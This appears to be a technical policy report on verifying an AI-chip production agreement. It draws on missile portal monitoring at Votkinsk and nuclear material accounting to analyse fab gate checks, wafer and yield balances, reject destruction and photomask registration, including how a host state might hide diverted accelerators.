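The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), which took effect in December 1994, limited long-range missiles instead of banning them, so the American inspectors at Votkinsk now had to count permitted missiles as well as look for forbidden ones. Lewis (2009), in *Votkinsk Portal Monitoring Facility*, explains that the count mattered because the missiles were mobile and designed to be hard to find once they had left the plant. AI chips are also much easier to count before buyers spread them among data centres.

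START did not allow X-ray imaging. Inspectors measured and visually inspected each canister and recorded a unique identifier on each missile, according to *Continuous Portal Monitoring under the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START)*, a fact sheet from the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency. Most of their equipment was simple, such as the tape measures, measuring rods, floodlights and magnetic sensors listed in the US State Department's *Annex 9 to the Inspection Protocol*. The host supplied the weight sensors, so inspectors would have needed a way to check that the host had not falsified the readings.

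The arrangement gradually became one-sided. Monitoring of a third plant, at Pavlograd in Ukraine, lasted only from January to May 1995. Russia's right to monitor an American missile plant at Promontory, Utah, lapsed in April 2001, a year after the United States gave notice that production there had stopped. INF monitoring at Votkinsk and Magna ended the next month. American monitors then remained in Russia under START, but no Russian monitors remained in the United States.

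Russia objected to this imbalance in the talks on a successor treaty (The Moscow Times, *START Pact Expires as Negotiators Press On*). The Bush administration had already agreed in November 2008 to end the monitoring (Arms Control Wonk, *Revisiting Votkinsk*, 2009). The United States later sought an extension, but Moscow refused, and the last 20 inspectors left on 4 December 2009 (AFP, *US, Russia uphold 'spirit' of expiring nuclear pact*, 2009). The successor treaty, New START, had no portal monitoring. It required each side to notify the other within 48 hours when a missile or other treaty-limited item left a production plant (NTI, *Treaty between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*).

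An AI agreement could become lopsided more quickly. Most accelerators designed in the United States are made in Taiwan, so a deal that covered only fabs in the United States and China would send many inspectors to China but give China little to inspect in return.

### What the monitoring could show

Baker finds no known major failure in the verification of the INF Treaty, START and New START. Portal monitoring was used alongside satellites, data exchanges and inspections of missile bases, so the record cannot show how well it would have worked alone. Portal monitoring did give the Americans strong evidence about a single site. After March 1990, it would have been very difficult to send an SS-20 out of Votkinsk by rail without the scanner showing it.

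Inspectors watching a plant's gates got no evidence about any other factory. The INF Treaty allowed up to 20 short-notice inspections a year at other declared sites, but not at missile production facilities. If the Soviet Union had built SS-20s at a secret plant, American inspectors at Votkinsk would have seen nothing unusual. Nuclear inspectors have had the same difficulty with undeclared sites.

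Russia later developed a missile that broke the INF Treaty, after the treaty's inspection rights had expired. By Baker's account, the United States raised the matter about five years after development began. Five years after that, US officials said Russia had deployed fewer than 100 of the missiles. Baker considers the delay tolerable because the United States probably discovered the missile before it gave Russia a substantial advantage. Five years would be far too long for AI chips, since a new generation of accelerators now appears about every year.

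### How far the comparison holds for chips

A missile is so large that it can leave a plant only by a road or railway built for heavy loads, and its range limits how small it can be. By contrast, the dies in Huawei's main accelerator of 2025 measure 665 square millimetres, and each weighs a little over a gram at full wafer thickness. The dies for 10,000 two-die accelerators would weigh less than 25 kilograms and fit in a suitcase.

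Whole wafers are easier to control. Fabs move them in sealed carriers that usually hold 25 each. Outside estimates of China's advanced production range from under 20,000 to about 60,000 wafers a month, which would fill roughly 180 to 550 carriers a week, spread over several plants. That is similar to the vehicle traffic at Magna, so a small team could handle that many carriers.

But a serious violation would need very few of those carriers. If a wafer holds 80 dies, half of them work and each accelerator uses two, one wafer yields 20 accelerators. Ten thousand accelerators, the lower end of Baker's range for a serious violation, would need 500 wafers, or 20 carriers in a year. Inspectors could miss the whole violation by missing one carrier every few weeks, which is about one in 500 at the lower estimate of production and one in 1,400 at the higher estimate.

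Identifying chips is a bigger problem than counting them. Inspectors at Votkinsk had to distinguish two types of missile, and could do so by a 20-centimetre difference in size. An advanced fab ships phone processors, network chips and accelerators in identical carriers, and nobody can tell what a die does by looking at it. Ansari points out that chips, unlike nuclear material, are not radioactive, so passive detectors at a border or gate will not find them.

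Die size is a partial equivalent of the 20 centimetres. A camera could measure it because the grid of dies is visible on a finished wafer. Huawei's recent accelerator dies measure 400 square millimetres or more, compared with about 137 for one of its phone chips. The test would distinguish most phone wafers from most accelerator wafers and reveal little that a rival could not learn by buying the products. However, a network switch chip can be as large as an accelerator die, and a designer who knew the threshold could split an accelerator into smaller dies.

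The packaging plant, where inspectors can recognise an accelerator by its memory stacks, most resembles Votkinsk. A checkpoint at the fab gate would be more like one for rocket motors, and would be useful mainly if other inspectors received the same carriers at the next plant.

### A gate check for a fab

*Portal Monitoring Considerations for Treaty Verification Applications* (2025), a technical report from US national laboratories and partners in South Korea and Australia, lists a defined perimeter, portal locations and sensor technology as the three things portal monitoring relies on. A fab could have all three. The table compares the rules used at missile plants with measures a fab agreement could adopt.

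| At the missile plants | Possible measure at a fab | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One portal for large loads and at most two other exits | One dock for wafers, with separate screened exits for staff, waste and equipment | Almost any crate or drum can hold a wafer |
| The host declares each large shipment in advance | The host declares the lot number, product and wafer count for every carrier | The host writes the records |
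| Inspectors weigh vehicles | Inspectors weigh each carrier, since a 12-inch wafer weighs about 128 grams | A phone wafer weighs the same as an accelerator wafer |
| X-ray images show the length of a stage | X-ray images show how many wafers a sealed carrier holds | The image does not identify the circuit |
| Eight canister openings a year | Inspectors open random carriers and measure the dies | Lawful chips can have dies of the same size |
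| A unique identifier on each START missile | A number marked on each wafer, and a seal on each carrier until it reaches the packaging plant | The host could mark two wafers with the same number |

Lot records would be useful even though the host writes them. A fab's software tracks each lot, a batch of wafers that travel together, from machine to machine. To pass off a lot of AI accelerators as phone chips, the host would have to falsify a long history and make it match the customer's orders and the packaging plant's receipts. Baker argues that detailed declarations force a cheating state to tell more detailed lies, which are easier to disprove. Syria, for example, said it had bought a mineral for hospital radiation rooms, but the shipping papers listed its use as acid filtration.

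An agreement could also put the burden of proof on the host, as the INF Treaty did, by counting every wafer from an advanced production line as an accelerator wafer unless the host showed otherwise. For a phone wafer, measuring the dies might be enough. For a large network chip, the host might have to hand over a sample for testing or let inspectors follow the lot to its buyer. This would be slow and would fall hardest on companies that make lawful chips, but inspectors would not have to recognise every accelerator themselves.

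### Gates alone or inspectors inside

The argument for keeping inspectors at the gates is mainly political. Inspectors outside the building cannot see the machines, where most of a fab's trade secrets are. The Soviet Union let Americans live at the entrance to one of its most secret factories, but it might well have refused to let them onto the assembly floor. Monitoring also took few people, at most 30 at each plant.

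Gate inspectors, however, see only what leaves. Unlike a missile, a chip can be of military use without leaving the factory. If a fab's perimeter also enclosed a packaging line and a data centre, the host could make accelerators and run them without sending any through the gate. The agreement would have to forbid such a layout, and somebody would have to go inside to check. Somebody would also have to check inside for compliance with a rule against cutting wafers at the fab. That rule would mean the smallest object inspectors had to look for at the gate was a whole wafer, 30 centimetres across.

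Scher and Thiergart favour going inside, and list human inspectors, cameras, employee interviews and inventory audits. Wasil and colleagues also suggest continuous monitoring of fabs. The chip industry has a modest precedent. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, tracking chips used to mean having one or more employees watch a production run at the fab and follow the chips to their destination. Those employees knew which run to follow, but treaty inspectors would also have to make sure there were no other runs.

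Two inspection posts inside the plant would add the most, one where blank wafers enter the line and one at wafer test. Inspectors could compare the wafers that went in with those that came out, much as nuclear inspectors account for uranium, without seeing the machines in between.

Monitoring the gates alone might be enough for an agreement that capped the total number of advanced wafers, because inspectors can count the carriers and confirm their contents by weighing and X-raying them. It would not be enough for a cap on AI chips at a fab that also makes other products. The host would then have to accept either inspectors at wafer test or a rule that every unexplained wafer counts against its limit.

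## Can AI chips be counted from wafers and yield?

Inspectors could count AI chips from wafers if they accounted for every die on every wafer, including those that fail. Multiplying the number of wafers by an estimated yield would not be accurate enough. On a line that starts 5,000 accelerator wafers a month, an error of less than half a percentage point in the yield would hide 10,000 accelerators a year, the lower end of Baker's range for a serious violation.

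### The accounts of a fab

A material balance compares what entered a plant with what left it, what the plant scrapped and what is still inside. Counting AI chips takes three linked accounts, because the unit counted changes from wafers to dies to finished chips.

Wafers in the line at the start + wafers started = wafers finished + wafers scrapped + wafers in the line at the end

Gross dies on the finished wafers = good dies + rejected dies

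Stored dies and chips at the start + new good dies = dies in chips shipped + dies lost in packaging and final test + stored dies and chips at the end

The third account counts each chip as the number of dies it contains. If any of the three accounts does not add up, either a record is wrong or something is missing.

Monitor wafers, which carry no product and are used by engineers to check the machines, are easy to overlook. A host could label product wafers as monitor wafers, so the first account has to include all monitor wafers. The stock of good dies is also easy to overlook, and it can be very large when memory runs short, as Patel and colleagues expected at Huawei in 2025.

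Outsiders lack even the first figure needed for this count, the number of wafers started for AI chips. The OECD notes that the industry datasets from SEMI and TechInsights do not break down wafer starts by process technology, let alone by product, so the host has to supply the figures.

### Dies on a wafer

The number of whole dies that fit on a round wafer is roughly

N = πd² / 4A − πd / √(2A)

where N is the number of gross dies, d is the diameter of the wafer and A is the area of one die. The first term is the area of the wafer divided by the area of a die. The second subtracts the dies that the round edge would cut off. *SIAM* (2021), a paper on AI processors built from several dies, uses this formula to estimate manufacturing cost.

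The compute die of Huawei's Ascend 910B measures 21.32 by 31.22 millimetres, or about 665 square millimetres, according to *Huawei's homegrown AI chip examined* in Tom's Hardware. The formula gives 80 dies (106 minus 26) on a 300-millimetre wafer, and about 143 for the 400-square-millimetre dies in the Ascend 950.

The formula is more useful for checking claims from outside the fab, because inspectors inside could count the dies on one finished wafer. Patel and colleagues write that SMIC needs at most 20,000 wafers a month to make millions of Ascend dies a month. At 80 of the larger dies per wafer, 20,000 wafers hold only 1.6 million, even before any defects, so the claim is too high for that die.

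### The share that works

The simplest model of yield treats fatal defects as specks that fall at random on the wafer. The share of dies that escape them all is

Y = e^(−DA)

where Y is the yield, D is the average number of fatal defects per square centimetre, A is the die area in square centimetres and e is about 2.718. This is the Poisson model.

Real defects tend to cluster, as *Statistical Yield Modeling for IC Manufacture* explains. Clustering raises the yield, because several defects may land on the same die and a die can fail only once. The negative binomial model allows for this by letting the expected number of defects vary from chip to chip:

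Y = (1 + DA/α)^(−α)

α is the cluster parameter, which is small when defects cluster strongly. Above 4 or 5, clustering has so little effect that the two models give nearly the same results. *Chiplet Actuary* (2022), a cost model for chips with several dies, lists the negative binomial model as one of the most widely used.

The result depends heavily on the defect density, and published figures for 7 nm-class processes differ. *Simultaneous Multi-die Floorplanning and Technology Assignment* (2025) quotes 0.09 defects per square centimetre and a cluster parameter of 10. With those values, 56 per cent of the large Ascend dies would work (55 per cent under the Poisson model).

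Yield estimates for SMIC are lower. TechNode's *Huawei to ship 700,000 Ascend AI chips in 2025 despite yield challenges* (2025) reports a Mizuho Securities estimate of about 30 per cent for the Ascend 910C. If that is the yield for single dies, it implies about 0.18 defects per square centimetre. Epoch AI's phone-chip example, which gave 18 per cent for the large die, implies 0.26. On these figures, 5,000 wafers could hold between 70,000 and 220,000 good dies.

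### An illustrative diversion

The example below uses an illustrative 5,000 wafers a month, because no public source gives the number of accelerator wafers SMIC starts. That figure is about the right size. At the yields in the table, the 1.5 million Ascend chips that Epoch AI forecasts for 2026 would take roughly 5,500 wafers a month if SMIC made every die.

| | Accelerator with two 665 mm² dies | Accelerator with two 400 mm² dies |
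|---|---|---|
| Wafers a month | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Gross dies per wafer | 80 | 143 |
| Gross dies a month | 400,000 | 715,000 |
| Yield at 0.18 defects per cm² (Poisson) | 30% | 49% |
| Good dies a month | 120,000 | 348,000 |
| Accelerators a month, ignoring packaging losses | 60,000 | 174,000 |
| Dies in a gap of five percentage points | 20,000 | 35,750 |
| Accelerators in that gap | 10,000 | About 18,000 |

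If the host reports that 30 per cent of the large dies work when the true figure is 35 per cent, it would have 20,000 undeclared dies a month, enough for 10,000 accelerators. In ten months it could build 100,000, the upper end of Baker's range. To justify the false figure, it would only have to claim a defect density of 0.18 when the real one was 0.16.

Huawei probably moved to smaller dies to improve its yield, according to Epoch AI. The change also makes cheating harder to detect, because each percentage point of yield now represents more accelerators. Higher production volume has the same effect. At 20,000 wafers a month, a five-point gap in the yield of the larger die would amount to 40,000 accelerators.

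### How yield can hide diversion

A low yield is not suspicious in itself, because a new process typically starts with a low yield and improves as the fab refines it, as Grunewald and Phenicie explain. Starting yields also differ widely, even between established manufacturers. Samsung's first 3 nm process reportedly yielded 10 to 20 per cent when mass production began in 2022, and TSMC's reportedly yielded 60 to 80 per cent a few months later. An inspector therefore could not use one company's record to show that another's figures were false.

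The host also learns the true yield first, when it tests the wafers. If it under-reported from the first month, inspectors would see a smooth curve with no sudden drop to question. It could also report honestly for a year and then conceal an improvement. Reporting a five-point gain three months late would leave it with 60,000 spare dies. Chance couldn't plausibly explain a gap this large, because random variation in a month's total would typically be about 300 dies if dies failed independently. But inspectors don't know the true average, so they can't tell that the gap exists from the reported yield alone.

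Better knowledge of the defects would only partly help, because the estimate also depends on the yield model. At 0.18 defects per square centimetre, the Poisson model gives a yield of 30 per cent, while the negative binomial model with a cluster parameter of 2 gives 39 per cent. An inspector who knew the defect density exactly could still be wrong about the yield by nine percentage points, almost twice the gap in the example.

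A die can also work with only some of its cores switched on. Huawei's second generation of Ascend chips had fewer AI cores than the first, and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology suggested that either poor yields had forced Huawei to leave some cores switched off or Huawei had designed a smaller die. The measurements reported by Tom's Hardware count against the second explanation, because the 910B's die is larger than the original's.

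Manufacturers plan for such losses. *Lifecycle Cost-Effectiveness Modeling for Redundancy-Enhanced Multi-Chiplet Architectures* (2026) simulates random faults to find how many dies remain usable when the design tolerates some damage. It calls this the effective yield.

In a hypothetical die, 25 cores take up half the area, and the other half holds circuits that must be perfect. If 30 per cent of these dies have no defects, about 48 per cent have at most one dead core and no other defects, and about 54 per cent have at most two. By secretly accepting up to two dead cores instead of none, the host in the example would gain more than 90,000 usable dies a month. It would not have to falsify the test results, only keep the dies that its declared standard rejected. A secret computing project could use chips that Huawei would not want to sell.

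Losses also occur at stages other than wafer test. For a conventional single-die chip, *Chiplet Actuary* multiplies the yields of the wafer, the die, the packaging and the final test. If the host understated each of these four yields by 2 per cent, it would hide nearly 8 per cent of its output. The calculation is more complicated for accelerators with several dies, where one packaging failure can waste two good dies and all the memory beside them.

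Chip designers have a similar worry about the factories they hire. *A Survey on Split Manufacturing* (2020) lists overbuilding, in which a foundry makes more chips than the customer ordered, among the known threats to hardware. A customer who loses sales to surplus chips has a reason to investigate, but Huawei would have none if the surplus went to a project of its own government.

### Lessons from nuclear accounting

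Nuclear inspectors face much the same problem with uranium and plutonium. They take a plant's stock at the start of a period, add what it received, subtract what it shipped or discarded, and compare the result with the stock they find. The difference is called "material unaccounted for" (European Nuclear Society, *Material unaccounted for*).

The gap is rarely zero even at an honest plant, because nobody can weigh every trace of powder in the pipes. If a plant handles 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 per cent, its books could be wrong by 80 kilograms without any cheating.

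The IAEA, the international agency that inspects civil nuclear plants, judges such errors against a "significant quantity", which is roughly the amount of material at which it cannot rule out that a state could make a bomb. A significant quantity is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The imaginary plant's measurement error would therefore be ten significant quantities.

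An AI agreement would need a similar threshold. If it were 10,000 two-die accelerators, the significant quantity would be 20,000 good dies, plus an allowance for packaging losses. A line that starts 60,000 wafers a year prints 4.8 million large dies, so 20,000 is about 0.4 per cent of the total. Inspectors who relied on yield would have to know the year's average to within 0.4 of a percentage point, but the published inputs give yields from 18 to 55 per cent.

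The task would become even harder if dangerous training needed fewer chips. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that production tracking would in principle keep working, because inspectors follow each chip individually. But that argument doesn't apply if inspectors only estimate the number of chips from wafers and yield. With a threshold of 1,000 accelerators, they would have to know the yield to within 0.04 of a percentage point.

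Wafers and dies are separate objects, so a plant can count them without the errors that come with measuring plutonium in solution. An inspector who estimates the yield instead of counting the dies gives up this advantage.

The IAEA's list of concealment methods applies to fabs with little change. A state can exaggerate what it has discarded, under-report what it has produced, or keep its thefts within the expected accounting error. It can also exploit differences between a shipper's figures and a receiver's, leave dummies in place of what it took, or borrow material from another site during an inspection.

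Borrowing would be particularly easy at SMIC. Patel and colleagues reported in 2024 that an automated overhead track carries wafers between two of its fabs, which operate as one plant although US export controls treat them separately. Inspectors would have to put both buildings in one set of accounts and count the wafers in both at the same time.

Inspectors could also use the nuclear rules to decide how often to count. The IAEA considers how quickly a state could turn each material into weapon components, which it estimates at 7 to 10 days for plutonium metal and 3 to 12 months for low-enriched uranium. By the same logic, inspectors should check stored good dies more often than half-finished wafers, which still need weeks or months of work.

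### Counting the rejects

Every finished wafer of a given design has the same number of die positions. If inspectors know how many wafers the fab finished, count the rejected dies, and watch them being destroyed, they can find the number of good dies by subtraction, without a model of yield.

In the example, a host that declares a 30 per cent yield must hand over 280,000 rejects a month. If the true yield is 35 per cent, it has only 260,000 rejects. It must either declare the 20,000 extra good dies or find 20,000 objects that look like failed accelerator dies.

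Inspectors could test for fakes by sampling rejects at random before they are destroyed. If 20,000 of the 280,000 were fake, a sample of 32 would have a better than 90 per cent chance of including at least one. They would have to recognise it, perhaps by comparing the die's circuits under a microscope with those of a known accelerator, or by powering up the parts that should still work. A convincing fake would need most of the same manufacturing steps as a real die, on a wafer that inspectors might have counted.

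The counting would normally happen at the packaging plant, because good and bad dies are on the same wafer until a machine cuts it. At full wafer thickness, 280,000 large dies weigh about 340 kilograms, so a modest crusher could handle them. Alternatively, a laser could cut through each rejected die right after wafer test, before the wafer leaves the fab.

Wafers that the fab scraps whole need the same treatment. At a 30 per cent yield, a wafer holds 24 good large dies, so 10,000 accelerators need about 830 wafers. That is 1.4 per cent of the line's annual wafer starts, a loss that a host could plausibly blame on breakages and processing errors. Packages that fail the final test also need this treatment, because someone might recover the dies or run the chip at a lower speed.

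Destroying failed dies would cause some trouble for honest manufacturers. Their engineers study these dies to improve the process, and would need to keep some in a sealed and numbered store. Baker suggests a similar alternative for finished chips, storing them until they are obsolete before disposing of them. Companies could keep selling partly defective dies, but the agreement would have to count each one as an accelerator die. Inspectors would also learn the exact yield from the reject count, and fabs guard yield figures closely.

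Scher and colleagues propose a rule for broken chips that would close most of the gap in the example if it also covered dies. A die would count against the host's limit unless inspectors had seen it destroyed, so the host would gain nothing by understating its yield.

### Using the fab's own records

Fabs keep most of the records that inspectors would want, because engineers need them to trace why a wafer failed. Collecting these records takes little extra work. Grunewald and Phenicie describe wafer fabrication as almost fully automated, with machines that regularly check wafers for defects.

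| Record | What it contains | Possible independent check |
|---|---|---|
| Wafer identity | A code that a laser marks near the edge of the wafer | Inspectors' cameras read the codes where wafers enter the line and at wafer test |
| Lot history | Every step a batch went through, including splits, repeated steps and scrapped wafers | Inspectors choose lots at random and ask to see them |
| Tool log | The time, settings and wafers for each run of a machine | Sensors on the machine or its power supply count the runs |
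| Wafer-test map | The result for every die position on the wafer | Inspectors retest a sample of wafers and compare the maps with the number of rejects destroyed |

The wafer-test map matters most for the die account because it gives the position and grade of each die. To hide good dies, a host would have to change their grades on thousands of maps. Inspectors could make this risky by requiring the host to submit each day's maps before it knew which wafers they would retest, and to keep the wafers for a few days afterwards. Baker similarly proposes a minimum holding period for finished chips at storage sites and data centres, so that an operator cannot always claim to have just shipped the chips inspectors ask to see.

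All four records come from the host's computers, so their agreement is weak evidence on its own. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes that inspectors compare declared production with fab output logs, customs and shipping documents, and large computing companies' purchases, in routine and surprise audits. The instruments on machines and checks on material purchases that Baker describes, and the continuous video of key machines that Shavit mentions, would add evidence from outside the host's software.

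Sensors that record only totals have the same weakness as yield estimates. Suppose each wafer passes through lithography 70 times, an invented but realistic figure. A line that starts 5,000 wafers a month would then make 350,000 exposures a month. Seventy hidden wafers a month, enough for about 10,000 accelerators a year, would add 4,900 exposures, or 1.4 per cent. The host could log the extra exposures as rework, in which a fab strips off a faulty pattern and prints it again. Power use and chemical purchases would be even less precise measures of production.

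Cameras that read the code on each wafer would be much better, because inspectors could then go back to counting wafers. The cameras would detect an unlisted wafer immediately. If the host gave two wafers the same code, both would have to pass through the same kinds of machine, and the cameras would probably soon record the code in two places at times impossible for a single wafer. The cameras would need to cover every route into the lithography machines, and inspectors would need confidence that the host could not alter the images.

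### Wafers still in the line

Engineers commonly allow 1 to 1.5 days per mask layer, so a process with 80 layers would take 80 to 120 days before packaging and final test. Epoch AI's figure of five months from memory wafer to accelerator is a modelling assumption, not a measurement from a Chinese plant.

The delay means inspectors cannot simply compare one month's wafer starts with the same month's output. Patel and colleagues forecast that SMIC's advanced capacity will grow from 45,000 to 60,000 wafers a month during 2026, or by about 1,250 each month. If wafers took three months to finish, monthly output would be about 3,750 wafers below monthly starts all year, even if nobody diverted any.

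Inspectors must count the wafers on the production line to tell whether its inventory has grown or wafers have been stolen. A line that starts 5,000 wafers a month and takes three months to process each one holds about 15,000. Those wafers would yield enough large dies for 180,000 accelerators, so the dies for 10,000 accelerators would make up less than 6 per cent of the total.

A fab cannot stop production for a stocktake because some half-finished wafers spoil if they wait too long between steps. Inspectors could instead copy the host's wafer list at a time they choose, then use cameras to read each wafer's code when its carrier next stops at a machine. The 15,000 wafers would fill about 600 carriers, and most should pass a camera within a few days. The host would have to produce any wafer that did not appear, or its remains.

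## Can photomasks show which chip design a fab is printing?

Cameras that read wafer codes could give inspectors a good count of wafers, but a code does not show which chip is on the wafer. Photomasks can show this, because a fab cannot mass-produce a design without a complete set of masks for it. If inspectors knew what was on every mask in the plant and how often the fab used each one, they could work out how many wafers of each design it had printed. They would also need evidence that the fab had no other masks.

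### From a layout file to a set of masks

Mask shops normally receive layouts in one of two standard file formats, GDSII or the newer OASIS. Inspectors could therefore open a Chinese design even if Huawei had drawn it with its own software.

A mask differs from the chip layout it is made from. The smallest features on a 7 nm-class chip are much finer than the wavelength of the light that prints them, so the image blurs. Software corrects for this by distorting the shapes in advance and adding thin extra lines, called assist features, which sharpen nearby shapes but do not print. Assist features became standard across the industry within a few years, according to a panellist in Semiconductor Engineering's *Expert Panel Sees History Of Continuous Photomask Innovations As Key*. An inspector who compared an honest mask with the original layout would therefore find differences everywhere. The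 inspector has to compare the mask with the corrected file instead, and someone has to show that the corrected file came from the agreed layout.

A mask shop then draws the corrected pattern on a quartz plate with an electron beam or a laser. The eBeam Initiative (2018), an industry group, surveyed mask makers and found that a common type of electron-beam writer took an average of nearly 8.3 hours per mask. The largest file for a single layer was 3.2 terabytes. Newer writers are faster, and Baker and colleagues mention one with 260,000 beams.

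An older process may need 30 masks and the most advanced 70 to 80, according to a late-2023 news report that Nenni reposted in *Photomask in shortage from China and AI chip development*. SMIC probably needs at least as many for a 7 nm-class chip because it has no extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which can print very fine patterns in one exposure. Without them, it has to build up the finest layers in several steps with older equipment.

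Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, took apart a Huawei phone processor and worked out some of these steps. Its finest metal lines are 32.5 nanometres apart, which suggests quadruple patterning. The fab prints coarse lines, coats their sides, uses the coating to define finer lines, and then repeats the coating step on those. Extra masks cut the lines where the circuit needs gaps. The next two metal layers appear to need only double patterning. Ahmad and Wagner do not give a mask total, so the examples below assume 80.

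Some masks reveal little about the chip. Ahmad and Wagner infer that SMIC forms the transistors' fins from a regular grid that covers the whole die. The mask for that grid might look much the same for a phone processor as for an accelerator. The masks used to cut the lines and connect the layers would show the difference, so inspectors who checked only a few masks could easily choose the wrong ones.

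A 7 nm-class mask set costs around $10 million, according to rough industry figures, but SMIC publishes no price. A second set would add $1,000 to the cost of each chip if spread over 10,000 secret accelerators, or $100 if spread over 100,000. Baker and colleagues use a price of $30,000 for an H100, so the cost of masks would not stop a determined state. Replacing one mask in an existing set would cost far less than buying a second set.

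### Who makes SMIC's masks

SMIC appears to make at least some of its own masks, but the evidence in Nenni's thread is weak because it comes from forum users. One user writes that SMIC claims to have its own mask shop, run by a former TSMC employee, but doubts that SMIC controls everything needed to make masks. The news report itself names three large independent mask makers, Toppan, Photronics and Dai Nippon Printing, and describes Chinese chip companies paying extra for faster delivery.

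Independent Chinese mask makers seem to be well behind. A post in the forum thread *Chinese semiconductor thread II* describes a new line at Longtu Photomask that would make 15,000 masks a year. At the time, Longtu was mass-producing masks for 90 nm chips and trying out 65 nm masks. The post adds that Chinese fabs relied on American and Japanese imports even for 40 to 28 nm masks. If this is right, the finest masks for Ascend chips most likely come from SMIC's own mask shop.

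The coarser masks could come from shops other than SMIC's. The top two metal layers in the chip that Ahmad and Wagner examined have lines 1,920 and 4,600 nanometres apart, and much simpler mask shops could make the masks for them. The set of masks for one chip might therefore come from two or three shops. Inspectors posted only at SMIC's mask shop could miss some of the masks, so they would also have to check masks as they arrived at the fab.

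### Controlling the masks

*Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (2026) lists several parties who could alter a design on its way to the wafer, including someone who intercepts the file, a rogue engineer and the foundry. An agreement would have to cover the whole route, which it could do in six steps.

1. The host registers the agreed layout and its cryptographic hash, a short string calculated from the file. Changing a single shape changes the hash, so inspectors can later tell whether they are looking at the same file. The host also registers a hash of the corrected file for each mask. Other inspectors would have to check the layout itself for backdoors.
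2. At the mask shop, inspectors watch a machine compare each finished mask with its file. Mask shops already do this to find defects. Inspectors could test the machine from time to time by giving it a mask with a known error.
3. Inspectors record each mask's identity and seal it in its carrying case. Masks already have barcodes and ID numbers, according to *Digital Twin for Secure Semiconductor Lifecycle Management* (2022), but a host could put the same barcode on two masks. A microscope image of tiny irregularities in one corner would be harder to copy.
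4. At the fab, a camera records every mask that goes into a scanner, the machine that exposes the wafers. The scanner's own log adds the number of wafers and the part of the mask it used.
5. Inspectors attend every repair and the making of every copy, and compare the mask with its file again afterwards. Repair tools add or remove material, so they could also change a circuit.
6. When the fab retires a mask, inspectors watch its destruction.

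The fab would have to register all its masks, including those for phone chips, because it could otherwise label an accelerator mask as something else. Inspectors could check most non-accelerator masks quickly by looking at the outlines of the dies, without studying their circuits. A standard scanner exposes an area of at most 26 by 33 millimetres at a time. The 910B's die fills most of that area, so its mask holds one die, while a mask for a 140-square-millimetre phone chip can hold four to six.

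These controls would be most useful against changes to the hardware. For example, a chip's permanent start-up code is often stored in memory whose contents depend on one or two masks. To print chips with different start-up code, the host would need at least one new mask, and an unregistered mask in a scanner would be a violation whatever its pattern.

Mask inspection might also catch changes that are hard to see in a finished chip. Some backdoors alter only the doping, which sets the electrical properties of parts of the silicon. *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2022) tests a detection method on chips but excludes such backdoors. If the change required a different mask for the doping step, inspectors could find it by comparing that mask with its file.

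The same paper shows why inspecting the masks once would not be enough. In its example, a foundry makes at least 100 chips for bank login cards and uses a separate mask to put a backdoor in only a few of them. Standard tests of the batch would probably miss those few. A fab could likewise swap one mask while printing a few lots of accelerators, then put the original back. Inspectors would need a record of every mask loading to notice the swap.

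### A second count of wafers

Mask records would also give inspectors a count of wafers for each product, separate from the wafer codes and lot histories. Every finished wafer must pass under every mask in its set at least once. After inspectors add together the use of any copies of the same mask, the least-used mask therefore gives the maximum number of wafers the fab can have finished.

Suppose a fab declares 5,000 accelerator wafers a month and has to repeat between 0.2 and 3 per cent of its exposures, depending on the layer. If the number of half-finished wafers stays the same, the least-used mask will record about 5,010 wafer passes, and the fab cannot have finished more wafers than that. With 70 secret wafers, the lowest count would rise to about 5,080, and the host would have to claim at least 80 repeats on each of the 80 masks, including those for coarse layers that rarely go wrong.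 If only a plant-wide total of exposures were counted, the host could pass off the same 70 wafers as ordinary rework.

The host could avoid raising these counts by printing the secret wafers with a duplicate set of masks. But those masks would still have to go through a scanner, where the camera would record a mask that was not on the register. The count is therefore reliable only if every scanner is monitored. A single unmonitored scanner could not make whole chips in quantity, but it could print the one layer that the host wanted to change.

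### Who would know about a changed mask

Changing a mask normally involves many people. One of the 18 experts Baker and colleagues interviewed, who had worked in hardware manufacturing, said that many people at the company would by default know about a change to an existing chip's masks. The change usually leaves a paper trail and needs several layers of sign-off. Software requires approvals before the change can go ahead, and the company tests for physical anomalies. Baker and colleagues do not report how many people must approve a change.

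This is encouraging for inspectors, because each person who knows about a change is a possible whistleblower. Inspectors could also ask for the approval records and interview some of the signers. But this is one person's account of normal practice, and the approvals are meant to protect the company from mistakes, not to protect other states. A government that wanted a secret change could tell SMIC to use a shorter process. It could also present the change as a routine fix, and most of the people approving it would have no reason to ask what it was for.

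A backdoor present in the original design would not trigger this process, since nobody would be changing an existing chip.

### Ways around mask control

The host could have masks made in secret and bring them into the fab. A mask is a quartz plate about 15 centimetres square that weighs about 300 grams, so a full set would fit in the back of a car. Inspectors at the gate would have to search what enters as well as what leaves. They would have a better chance of finding the masks at the scanners, where the fab must use them.

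Masks at another fab are a bigger problem. Ahmad and Wagner report that SMIC is licensing its N+2 and N+3 processes to Hua Hong at the government's direction. A second fab with the same process could print the same designs from its own masks, so the register would have to cover both companies. Records at SMIC also would not have revealed the TSMC dies that reached Huawei, because SMIC did not print them.

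Honest fabs also change masks often. Designers fix faults, and engineers adjust the corrections as they learn more about the process, sometimes without changing the layout. If each of the 15 or so Chinese designers competing for SMIC's 7 nm capacity introduced one chip a year, inspectors would have 1,200 new masks to check each year, not counting revisions. Software could compare the old and new files for each revision and show only the shapes that had changed. A change far from the root of trust might need less attention, although it could still affect how the chip behaves.

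Different chips can share a mask. Companies that want only a few prototypes often split the cost by putting several designs on one mask set. Two 400-square-millimetre dies could also fit on one mask, depending on their shape, and the host could make only one of them compliant. Inspectors would find this if they checked the whole mask, but not if they checked one die and assumed the other was the same. The scanner can also expose only part of a mask, so the log should record which part was exposed.

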